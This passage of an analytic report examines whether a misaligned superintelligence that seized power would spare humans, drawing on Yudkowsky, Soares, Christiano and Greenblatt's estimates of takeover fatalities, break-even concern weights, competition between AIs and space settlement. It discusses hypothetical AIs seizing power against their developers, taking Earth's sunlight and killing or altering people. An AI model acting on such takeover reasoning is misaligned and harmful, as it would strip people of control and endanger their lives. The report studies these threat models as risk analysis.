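Bostrom is less sure than Pearce that ancestor-simulations are wrong, because people generally regard the existence of the human race as very valuable. He points out that even if every advanced civilisation agreed that the simulations were wrong, each would still need a social structure that could effectively stop its members from running them.

That could be hard. By his own figures, someone using a planet-sized computer for a thousandth of a second could simulate 10,000 complete human histories, so a ban that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts might still let through more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

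A ban would be unnecessary if nobody wanted to run the simulations. Bostrom suggests that advanced beings might already know so much that ancestor-simulations would have no scientific value. They might also find recreation a less efficient source of pleasure than stimulating their brains directly. He concludes that if civilisations do not run these simulations, they must be very different from ours, with almost no rich individuals who have human-like desires and are free to act on them.

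A superintelligence with sole control of a civilisation's computers could enforce a ban far more easily, since nobody else could run anything without its permission. But the ban would then depend entirely on that agent's values. If it were mildly curious and indifferent to suffering, nobody could enforce the ban against it.

### Using suffering as evidence about simulators

If simulators would not allow suffering, our suffering suggests that we are not simulated. Pearce draws roughly this conclusion, and *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) argues for it at greater length. A simulator would know nearly everything about the simulation and have nearly complete power over it. So if we are simulated, natural disasters and childhood diseases are evidence that our simulators are not good. Facal thinks simulators would probably be good, and therefore concludes that we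 are probably not in a simulation.

Facal argues that the simulators would be good because only a highly cooperative civilisation could build such simulations, and cooperation requires concern for one's partners. This concern spreads to outsiders as groups grow and split. He believes that humans show this pattern, since deaths in war and murder rates have fallen over the long run, and many countries have abolished slavery and torture and given women the vote. An older civilisation would have had longer to widen its concern, which would probably include simulated people.

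The argument is weakest where it extends from partners to those who have nothing to offer. People became much better at cooperating during the twentieth century, and in the same period they built factory farms. Facal counts the growth of animal protection as progress, which it is, but a simulated person is more like a chicken than like a foreign trading partner, because the simulated person and the chicken are both completely in someone else's power and cannot refuse to cooperate. The argument applies even less to a superintelligence that has never needed partners.

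Facal considers several reasons why good simulators might still allow the suffering in a world like ours. They might be unable to intervene once the simulation is running. He answers that good simulators would build in an automatic stop for when the suffering became unbearable, but he concedes that we might not have reached that point. Perhaps a thousand years here take one second for them, and they haven't yet had time to switch it off. Or perhaps our suffering teaches them something that saves many lives in their own world, such as how to prevent a pandemic. Facal replies that they could have used simulated people who felt nothing. His general answer is that each of these explanations adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable.

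He also thinks a lone cruel simulator is unlikely, because simulating a whole universe would take the resources of many people. But Bostrom's simulations include only human minds and whatever those minds are about to notice, which one rich individual could easily afford.

Suppose, with the same assumptions as before, that moral progress persuades 99 percent of interested civilisations to give up ancestor-simulations. The interested fraction then falls from one in a hundred to one in 10,000, but the formula still gives 91 percent of people like us as simulated, nearly all of them by the civilisations that were not persuaded. Facal's argument lowers the probability that we are simulated, as he says, but that probability would be small only if the concern he expects were almost universal.

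Dainton uses suffering to argue in the opposite direction. He starts with a believer who is certain that a good God exists and can't understand why God would allow earthquakes and cancer. If our world is a simulation, fallible beings with advanced technology designed it, not God, and its natural evils result from their choices. Dainton compares asking why our world contains so much disease to asking why the *Grand Theft Auto* video games contain so much violence, since the designers are responsible in both cases.

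Dainton suggests that they might build simulated worlds for research, since the behaviour of a complicated system may be impossible to predict without running it, or as art or entertainment. He thinks that for a believer who finds no better explanation of natural evil, the suffering in our world makes it almost certain that we are simulated, even if our descendants would have little interest in running such simulations.

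The believer still has to explain why God lets the simulators cause this suffering. Dainton replies that our world's laws already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that most simulated people may have good lives. A defense based on free will would have to show that the simulators' freedom is worth the pain of everyone in their simulations, which is much harder to accept if one careless simulator can create billions of victims.

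In *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, Crummett (2020) compares Dainton's explanation with two older ones that also blame someone other than God, without taking a position on whether Dainton's is right overall. Some Christians attribute natural evil to humanity's fall into sin, but animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were humans. Others blame demons at war with angels. Crummett objects that an undecided war would be unlikely to produce natural laws so precisely suited to life. Two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials, each trying to tune it to a different station, would be unlikely to get a clear signal from a third.

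Facal and Dainton agree that whoever simulated our world would not be both fully informed and good. Facal is confident that simulators would be good, so he rejects the idea that we live in a simulation. Dainton's believer is confident that God is good, and blames the simulators for suffering instead. Crummett adds that the simulators might be indifferent rather than cruel, or might not have realised that the people they were simulating would be conscious.

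## How little concern would be enough to change the outcome

An indifferent superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth just by collecting all the sunlight. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often reply that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's small part of it. Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted in September 2024. He argues that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight, but would not give up even that without some concern for Earth.

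### The price of Earth's sunlight

Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with collectors because it always has some use for more energy. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d, so the fraction of the sunlight that reaches it is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, given its radius of 6.4 million metres and its distance of 150 billion metres from the Sun. A superintelligence that left Earth its sunlight would give up 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

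Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire worth about $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth. A stranger who asked would not get it. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a fancy cookie if he wanted one, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to.

Commenters on the essay thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given about $100 million to charity, which is less than a tenth of a percent of his fortune but more than a million times $77. One commenter thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Others pointed out that people would only be asking a superintelligence to let them keep what they already have, and that there is only one Earth to leave alone.

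Another commenter imagined a future AI replying that if it gave humans an Earth, all the earlier AI models would want one too. If a billion other claimants had an equally good case, satisfying them all would take 45 percent of the Sun's output. General generosity would therefore not be enough to save Earth. The superintelligence would also need some reason to favour humans over everyone else it could help. Humans do have an unusual claim, because they built the first AIs.

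### Why trade would not replace concern

People might hope to trade for their sunlight instead. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to support this, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

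Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, and does not account for the possibility that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land. Suppose trade with Sylvania is worth 3 units a year to Freedonia, but Freedonia could produce 1,000 units a year on the same land. Freedonia does better with trade than in isolation, but it does better still by conquering Sylvania if conquest takes few enough resources. Horses were in a similar position when cars arrived. They could still pull carts, but that work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered.

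Trade would protect Earth only if people could use its sunlight to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. That would be surprising, since the superintelligence would be much better at making things.

One critic of the essay replied that conquest has drawbacks too. People would resist, and other powerful agents might stop trusting an AI that robbed its trading partners, while the atoms in human bodies are worth very little. This is a good reason for an AI only somewhat stronger than humanity to keep trading. But an AI that could overcome all human resistance almost effortlessly would have to worry only about other powerful agents, if there were any.

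### The break-even weight

The model from the beginning of this report can show how much concern would be enough, once both goals are on the same scale. The project's value runs from 0, if it gets nothing, to 1, if it gets everything. Earth's value is 0 if the agent destroys it and 1 if the agent spares it. The weight the agent gives to Earth is now w, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for its project. As before, c is the cost share.

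An agent with linear preferences gets 1 − w if it takes everything, and (1 − w)(1 − c) + w if it spares Earth. Sparing Earth is better if

w > (1 − w)c

which rearranges to

w > c/(1 + c)

When c is tiny, c/(1 + c) nearly equals c, so the agent leaves Earth its sunlight if w is above about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even an agent that cared two billion times as much about its project as about Earth would still do so.

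Diminishing returns remove the threshold. Suppose the agent can give Earth any share s of its resources, and both goals have logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of a goal's share is worth the same amount. The agent then chooses s to maximise

w ln s + (1 − w) ln(1 − s)

The maximum is where w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), which means s = w. An agent that gave Earth a weight of one in a million would devote a millionth of its resources to it, or about 2,200 times Earth's sunlight. Earth would get something even from an agent with the faintest concern for it, but only because giving nothing is infinitely bad on a logarithmic curve. Some of the language models described earlier valued human lives on roughly such a curve, though nobody tested them with anything like these amounts.

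People could survive on far less than Earth's full sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's wealth would be less than a twentieth of a cent. Growing food takes more energy than the food contains. If crops captured 1 percent of the light that fell on them, feeding everyone would take a hundred times as much power, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

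The table shows what agents that control the Sun's output would do under different weights. The figure for survival includes only the energy that human bodies use.

| Weight on the goal | Linear, wants Earth left as it is | Linear, wants people to stay alive | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the sunlight | lets people die | gives nothing |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | takes the sunlight | lets people die | gives a twentieth of what human bodies need |
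| 10⁻¹² | takes the sunlight | keeps people alive | gives about 20 times the power humanity uses today |
| 10⁻⁹ | leaves the sunlight | keeps people alive | gives about twice Earth's sunlight |

An agent that wants only to keep people alive has no reason to leave Earth its sunlight, however much it values their survival. It could move people into shelters and power their bodies with a two-hundred-thousandth of that energy. More concern of this kind would make people safer but would not save the forests.

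### The cost of delay

An AI that spared people might give up more by delaying its industrial growth than by leaving them sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the side effects of rapid industrial growth would threaten people more than a shell around the Sun would. If factories kept doubling as fast as physics allowed, they could release enough heat to boil the oceans, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down or stop to build shelters.

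In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The reachable universe loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume every year, so a patient agent would lose about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything it could ever have from a year's delay, and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ from a month's. This fits Greenblatt's guess of well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains, might reduce that total by around a trillionth.

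If an agent is impatient enough to discount the future by 1 percent a year, it loses about 8 × 10⁻⁴ of all the value it could get by waiting a month, so its concern for people would have to be more than 50 million times as strong as a patient agent's to change the outcome. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are more likely to accept a deal from humans and less likely to seize power, since much of the value might be gone by the time they succeeded.

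### A trillionth of an AI's resources

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) doubts that an AI would have even this much concern unless people had solved most of the alignment problem, because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone to use the energy in sunlight and living things, and to stop people from building a second superintelligence that might compete with it. He agrees that an AI would spare humans if it liked them in the way some people like having horses around, which is why horses outlived their economic usefulness.

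Christiano disagreed in a comment on the essay. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more than the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they mostly don't believe in. Christiano expects most minds to have messy preferences too, so there are many chances for them to include a little concern. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and attributed most of that risk to conflict or other preferences rather than total indifference.

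In another exchange that year, they discussed what such concern would have to be like. Christiano meant a wish to help weaker beings get what they want, and he thought humanity devoted more than a millionth of its resources to this. Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way, but he thought there were too many other ways an AI could try to satisfy them. It might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived their own requests. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences without ever letting the baby grow up. Soares suspected that humans who met a young alien civilisation would rather teach the aliens about friendship than give them what they asked for.

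Christiano replied that people who want to help someone usually ask first, and try something else if the person hates the idea. He said they don't need a complete theory of the person's deepest wishes to avoid murdering that person. Soares answered that people can agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. But he came to think that an AI with strange values would be somewhat more likely to keep existing people and alter them to suit itself than to kill them.

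Christiano has the stronger argument about whether people would survive. Leaving someone alone is a fairly simple way to respect their wishes, and an AI could do it without resolving any of Soares's puzzles. But survival is a low standard, and Soares's examples are a good reason to doubt that people would like what an AI did with them if it cared about them only slightly.

### Whether the concern would last

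In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a slight preference for humans. They compare this to people's wish to preserve nature, which people with enough power probably wouldn't keep exactly as it is. If they let insect larvae go on eating animals alive, they might at least give the animals an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways too. Such changes can be improvements, as the anaesthetic would be for the animals being eaten, but that depends on whether the one making the changes cares about the same things as the one being changed.

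Another participant in the 2023 exchange doubted that an agent would still care about existing beings after much reflection. It might begin by caring about the people who happen to exist, but later see no reason to prefer them to all the other minds it could create. It would then replace them with beings it liked better. People who think this way about their own values have little reason to expect a superintelligence to act differently, but many other people would find it monstrous to replace their neighbours with happier strangers.

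Christiano took seriously the objection that continued training could remove an AI's kindness. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans were clever enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thought training would remove kindness only if kindness made the AI do worse in training, and AI companies mostly reward their models for treating people well.

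A more disturbing objection is that a trace of cruelty would take as few resources to satisfy as a trace of kindness. One commenter asked why an AI that had picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of enemies' suffering, or of power over others. The break-even formula applies equally to both, so if tormenting everyone took 10⁻¹⁴ of an agent's resources, a weight of 10⁻¹² on tormenting them would be more than enough for the agent to do it. Another commenter noted that people spend some money on protecting animals but far more on eating them.

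Christiano answered that an AI would gain little from spite in training, whereas humans could sometimes benefit from being spiteful. The commenter suggested that training AIs to compete against one another, or trying to teach them a sense of justice, might make them spiteful anyway. Christiano's answer is a reason to think cruelty is less likely than kindness, but an agent with slightly more cruelty than kindness might keep people alive only to hurt them, which would be worse for them than indifference.

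### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths

Greenblatt tries to turn these considerations into probabilities. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain without their consent and turns them into an extremely different person, but not if someone willingly becomes an upload.

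He thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and suffices. A slight motive could fail because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. They might also neglect to act on it, as people and organisations rarely do well at things they care extremely little about. He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, with a weight above one in a thousand, which would overcome most of these obstacles.

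After allowing for all this, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people and a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone. He adds another 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction to account for AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death.

The takeover itself adds about 5 more, and slight concern would do little to prevent those deaths. If sparing people lowered an AI's chance of success by one percentage point, the AI would give up about 1 percent of everything it hoped to gain, which is more than 20 million times what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI so powerful that it was sure to win could spare people without lowering its chances, but a weaker one would need to care about them a great deal.

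Much of the 85 percent comes from the possibility that somebody else would offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive, so the figure is not the chance that an AI would care about people. The offer might come from aliens the AI met later. It might also come from beings the AI could never meet, through acausal trade, in which each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. When a commenter asked, Greenblatt attributed about 60 percent of his confidence to trade.

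He later estimated a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, which would be enough for a delay of about six months. If 20 percent of these cases fail, as before, the chance that the AIs' own concern would save people is only 28 percent. For anyone who doubts that distant beings would give something in exchange for human survival, a figure closer to 28 percent than to 70 is more reasonable.

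One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave even lower figures: a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have any reason to spare people, and only about a 1 percent chance that the reason would be a preference they got from training. The reader thought that if an AI cared about actual people, alignment would have mostly worked, so the AI probably wouldn't have seized power. This seems too pessimistic about partial success, since many human usurpers have wanted power and still preferred not to kill everyone they ruled. But neither estimate is based on measurements, and Greenblatt describes his notes as very speculative.

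### When slight concern does not get a slight share

A commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. If peaches and apples have the same price, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, and still choose another galaxy over the humans every time.

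Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth of one's resources, regardless of what those resources could buy. For example, he said people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His definition avoids the objection, but it makes slight concern more demanding than it sounds. The weight w in the break-even formula does the same, because it measures concern for Earth against everything else the agent could have.

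The same reader gives an example of how large the difference can be. Suppose an AI counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000 points. It would then value 8 billion people as much as 8 million stars, so it would leave them the Sun and give up millions of other stars if their survival required it.

Suppose that sparing people means delaying this AI's expansion. If the reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, each year of delay puts about 70 billion stars out of its reach on average. It would wait about an hour to spare them. To wait a month, it would have to value each person at about three-quarters of a star.

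Greater wealth would not make this AI wait longer. If the reachable universe held ten times as many stars, each hour of delay would lose ten times as many, and the AI would wait only about six minutes. With diminishing returns, extra stars would matter less and less, and the AI could wait longer as its prospects improved. People's survival could therefore depend more on how an AI values additional resources than on whether it cares about people at all.

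The delay also depends on engineering. An AI that built its first collectors and probes from Mercury or the Moon might lose little time by leaving Earth alone, and one that expanded on Earth first could build shelters once it had enough factories. If better planning cut the delay from a month to half an hour, even this AI would spare everyone.

### Sparing people and preventing suffering

An agent that cared just enough to leave Earth its sunlight would also leave the planet's parasites and predators in place. Preventing suffering requires a different kind of concern, and the two can conflict. For example, an AI that moved people into shelters and let the oceans boil would end wild-animal suffering on Earth by killing all the animals.

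Helping Earth's wild animals without killing them might still take very little of a superintelligence's energy. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, far more than all larger animals combined. If the superintelligence used a milliwatt to look after each one, it would need 10¹⁶ watts, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output. That is less than a tenth of the power it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Machines using that much power would release about 500 times as much heat as humanity does now, so most of them would have to operate away from Earth. The superintelligence would also need to know which animals suffer and how to help one species without starving another, and having more energy would not necessarily help it learn this.

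Preventing suffering within the superintelligence's own projects could take far more of its resources than saving Earth's sunlight. In the earlier example of workers that might feel pain, a task took 100 units of energy with workers that suffered and 101 with workers that did not. If all the superintelligence's work were like this, using only workers that did not suffer would reduce its output by about 1 percent. By the break-even formula, an agent with linear preferences would accept that loss only if it gave preventing this suffering a weight of at least about 1 percent, some 20 million times the weight that would save Earth's sunlight.

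Expansion would widen the gap. There is only one Earth, so keeping it sunlit would take a millionth as large a share of resources from an agent with a million stars as from an agent with one. Using painless workers would still reduce the larger agent's output by 1 percent, because it would need more workers for each star it added.

Several superintelligences could share the burden if they could make binding agreements. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill discusses Tom Davidson's idea about moral public goods, such as ending poverty, which many people care about a little but not enough to pay for alone. Superintelligence might let each person contribute on the condition that the others do too.

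Suppose a thousand superintelligences have equal resources, and each gives the same weight to ending the suffering of all their workers. If one switched to painless workers on its own, it would lose 1 percent of its output and end only a thousandth of the suffering, so it would switch only if that weight were above about 91 percent. If they all agreed to switch together, a weight of about 1 percent would be enough. A single superintelligence that cared a little could leave Earth its sunlight without such an agreement, provided the others let it, because this would take less than a millionth of its resources.

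## Whether competition would override values

A superintelligence with no rivals can act on its values without being outcompeted. If it delays its expansion for a month to spare people, it loses a tiny part of the reachable universe, and nobody else takes the rest. Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton, meaning one that faces no significant opposition and can settle global policy alone. Much of his argument about resources concerns a singleton, and he acknowledges that rivals of similar power could change the outcome. Among such rivals, an agent that uses resources to help others will probably grow more slowly than one that doesn't, and may end up too small to matter.

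### Growing more slowly than a rival

Suppose two superintelligences start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows at a rate g. The other cares about suffering, spends a share c of its resources on relief and reinvests the rest, so it grows at g(1 − c). After a time T, the caring agent's size relative to its rival's is

e^(g(1 − c)T) / e^(gT) = e^(−gcT)

If gT is 50, the rival doubles in size about 72 times. The table shows what happens to the caring agent.

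| Share spent on relief | Size relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Earth's share of the Sun's output) | 99.999998% |

Competition removes concern for others far more readily when acting on it takes a lot of resources. An agent could leave Earth its sunlight and hardly fall behind, but if it insisted on workers that feel no pain and lost 1 percent of its output, it would end up well behind a rival that didn't. Even agents that began with 99 percent of all resources would finish with 40 percent if they devoted 10 percent to relief.

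Exponential growth might end sooner than this. Growing from the power humanity uses today to the Sun's whole output is a 20-trillion-fold increase, which makes gT about 31. If the caring agent spent 10 percent on relief, it would then end up at 5 percent of its rival's size.

Pausing growth briefly can set an agent further behind its rivals than permanently giving up a small share of its resources. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, but *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), by the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that it might someday double every two weeks. At that pace, an agent that stopped growing for four weeks to build shelters for people would end up a quarter of the size of a rival that started out equal and kept growing.

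The same pressure works against any use of resources that doesn't help an agent grow. An agent that spent 10 percent of its resources on computing digits of pi, or on tormenting its enemies, would fall behind just as quickly. But if causing suffering raised output, the practice would spread, because agents that did it would outgrow agents that refused.

Neither scarcity nor values fully explain such an outcome. Doubling both agents' resources would not change it, because only the ratio between their resources matters. Changing one agent's values would change both what it did and how much of the future it controlled.

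A patient agent could avoid falling behind by spending nothing on relief until the race was over, but that would be too late for animals that suffered and died during it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, so they could come to control a growing share of resources. Altruists may be unusually patient, but people who want to own galaxies or who follow a misguided ideology may be too.

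### The race to settle space

Once agents leave the Solar System, the speed of their probes limits their growth. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson works out what this might lead to. He imagines colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build an economy there and launch "seeds" to settle other oases. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. The colonists have different values, which they pass on to their descendants, and no authority controls them all.

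Colonists who stay longer at each star than their rivals fall behind, and the rivals claim the stars ahead of them. Suppose two groups travel ten light-years at a time at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One group stays 100 years at each star to build new ships, and the other stays 110 years because it also helps the local animals. After 120,000 years, the second group is about 770 light-years behind.

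Hanson concludes that after enough generations, only descendants of the fastest colonists would remain at the leading edge. They would put so much into speed that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis would survive to settle another. If more survived, some colonists could use the surplus to travel a little faster, and their descendants would take over the lead. Colonists at the edge would therefore have nothing to spare for luxuries, which by this standard include helping animals.

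Hanson is tentative about this forecast. In the 2008 essay, he gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. The essay also gives a reason to think that values could survive the race to colonize space. Most settled space would eventually be far behind the leading edge. Colonists would lose very little speed by leaving a few people behind at each star, so competition would select against this only weakly. Hanson expects a settled star to be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the values of those who stayed could shape the region for a very long time. Whether they helped animals would depend on those values.

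Carrying such values into space need not slow expansion much either. Instructions to relieve suffering later would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory. If they made a probe slower by one part in a billion, it would fall only about 16 light-years behind over the 16.5 billion light-years it could ever cover, while large galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart. Because the reachable universe is finite, this disadvantage would not keep growing until it became decisive, as it would in an endless universe.

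*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work on. If probes instead travelled very long distances, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies. Selection also needs variety. A superintelligence that checked its copies for errors could send out billions of probes with the same goals, and they would have no reason to race one another. The argument that competition would override values is therefore strongest if several agents with different goals set out at about the same time.

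### Whether there would be rivals

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

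Assadi thinks a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future. If competition would decide the future whenever all three are missing, the chance that it does is at least the chance that they are all missing. For example, if each has a 50 percent chance of existing when the others don't, competition has at least a 12.5 percent chance of deciding the future. To bring that minimum below 1 percent, each would need a chance of nearly 80 percent, and it is hard to be that confident about politics among agents that don't exist yet.

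A single superintelligence could act as a world government, and an early lead might be enough to make it one. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online post about space settlement, describes an argument that an agent with more than half of all resources could gain a growing share by refusing to trade. The argument assumes that an economy grows faster as it gets bigger. For instance, if an agent's growth rate is proportional to its size, an agent that starts with 60 percent of all resources quadruples in the time it takes one with 40 percent to double, which raises the leader's share to 75 percent.

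A leader might also use force. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that interceptors in orbit could attempt to destroy every rocket launched from today's fixed sites for $150 billion to $390 billion. Occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would raise a rival's expenses by only about 5 to 7 percent. A superintelligence might find ways around the interceptors, but the estimate suggests the power to exclude others from space isn't far beyond what a rich country could buy now.

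A singleton, a single agent in control of the world, would face no competitive pressure to put growth above its other goals, but the outcome would then depend on its values. If it were indifferent to suffering, there would be no rival to act differently.

### Agreements and borders

Rivals don't have to give up on relief if they all contribute. In the growth example, the caring agent shrinks relative to its rival because it spends a larger share on relief. If both spend 10 percent, their relative size stays the same however long they grow. The difficulty is making sure that neither cheats.

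Assadi illustrates this with two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed land 60-40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might use its new land to become even stronger and then demand more, so the weaker one may prefer to fight now.

Superintelligences may be able to bind themselves to promises in ways that countries can't. Bostrom suggests, for example, that one could openly adopt the goal of keeping its promises. Rivals could also build a machine together to enforce a treaty, though each would have to trust that the other hadn't sabotaged it. Assadi mentions a 2015 programming contest, based on a nuclear disarmament treaty, in which contestants had to write inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but would accept fake warheads as real.

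Frequent inspections would at least limit how much an agent could gain by cheating. One that secretly skipped a 10 percent contribution would be only about 7 percent larger than the honest agents by the time it had doubled in size. But inspections have to start early. Hanson argues that once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home can no longer control them.

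An early division of territory would require less trust. If each agent could easily defend its own stars, and no unclaimed stars remained, a slow-growing agent could spend 10 percent of its resources on relief and keep its territory. But borders would also protect cruel and indifferent agents. Suffering in their territory would continue unless someone persuaded or paid them to stop it.

### Trade between agents with different values

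When agents want different things, one may be able to pay another to give something up. An agent that only wants computing power has no special attachment to Earth, so another that cares about Earth's animals could offer it a larger planet elsewhere in exchange for Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make such deals easier by finding them, making them less expensive to arrange, and perhaps making contracts impossible to break.

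They are less hopeful about trade between agents with linear preferences and very specific aims. If each has its own ideal use for every galaxy, a compromise may give neither much. At best, two agents with equal resources can each double what they achieve, by finding a use for everything that fully satisfies both.

Relieving suffering could be an exception. In the earlier example, switching to painless workers reduced an agent's output by 1 percent. A caring agent could offer an indifferent one slightly more than that to make the switch. The indifferent agent would then get almost everything it wanted, and its workers would stop suffering. But the deal would move resources from the caring agent to the indifferent one. If they were still racing for territory, the caring agent might do better to wait until after the race to make the offer.

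### Sharing the price of relief

Trade could also help agents fund moral public goods, which are shared causes that each agent cares about too little to fund alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, argues that agreements to fund these goods could greatly affect the future.

Suppose relieving some suffering would take 1,000 units of resources, and each of a thousand superintelligences values the relief at 10 units. None would provide it alone. But if each contributes 1 unit, each gets something it values at 10, so they are all better off. With linear preferences, any group of more than a hundred such agents could benefit from splitting the total equally.

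In the essay's own example, a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it either with copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. If they don't coordinate, they all make copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for them than one galaxy of their own copies.

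This is the opposite of the usual worry about rivals. A single ruler with the same mild concern would have nobody to share the contribution with, and so would spend everything on copies. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, if people can coordinate. Without coordination, spreading power achieves nothing in this example, and it can do harm when selfish wants have diminishing returns, because a million people would each satisfy their own wants first and leave much less over than one ruler would.

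Coordination is difficult because each agent would rather let the others contribute. In the example with a thousand superintelligences, an agent that contributes gains 9 units overall, while one that gets the relief without contributing gains 10. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would void it. Even if each agent were independently 99.9 percent likely to sign, all thousand would sign only about 37 percent of the time.

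Requiring only 900 signatures would make the contract less fragile but bring back the temptation not to sign. Suppose each of the other 999 agents has a 90 percent chance of signing. The last agent's signature then has about a 4 percent chance of deciding the outcome and nearly a 50 percent chance of being unnecessary. If the signatories split the required contribution, signing gives the agent a small chance of gaining about 9 units and a much larger chance of giving up 1.1 units for something that would have happened anyway. On average, the agent does better by not signing.

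Agents that could rewrite themselves would have another way to avoid paying. If an agent expected others to offer it a contract to help pay for relieving suffering, it could delete its concern for suffering and truthfully reply that the relief was worth nothing to it. The others might then pay without it, which would be a gain by its original values. But if they all reasoned this way, nobody would be left to pay. Forethought doubts that purely voluntary contracts can solve this, and prefers a government that can tax everyone to pay for what they vote for.

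A more speculative solution is evidential cooperation in large worlds. An agent might believe that the universe contains huge numbers of distant agents who reason as it does, so its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. It can then expect many of them to spend resources on relief if it does, and to leave relief to others if it doesn't. Even a single ruler with only mild concern could then have a reason to act on it. But this works only if the agent accepts that kind of reasoning and thinks its choices are closely enough linked to theirs.

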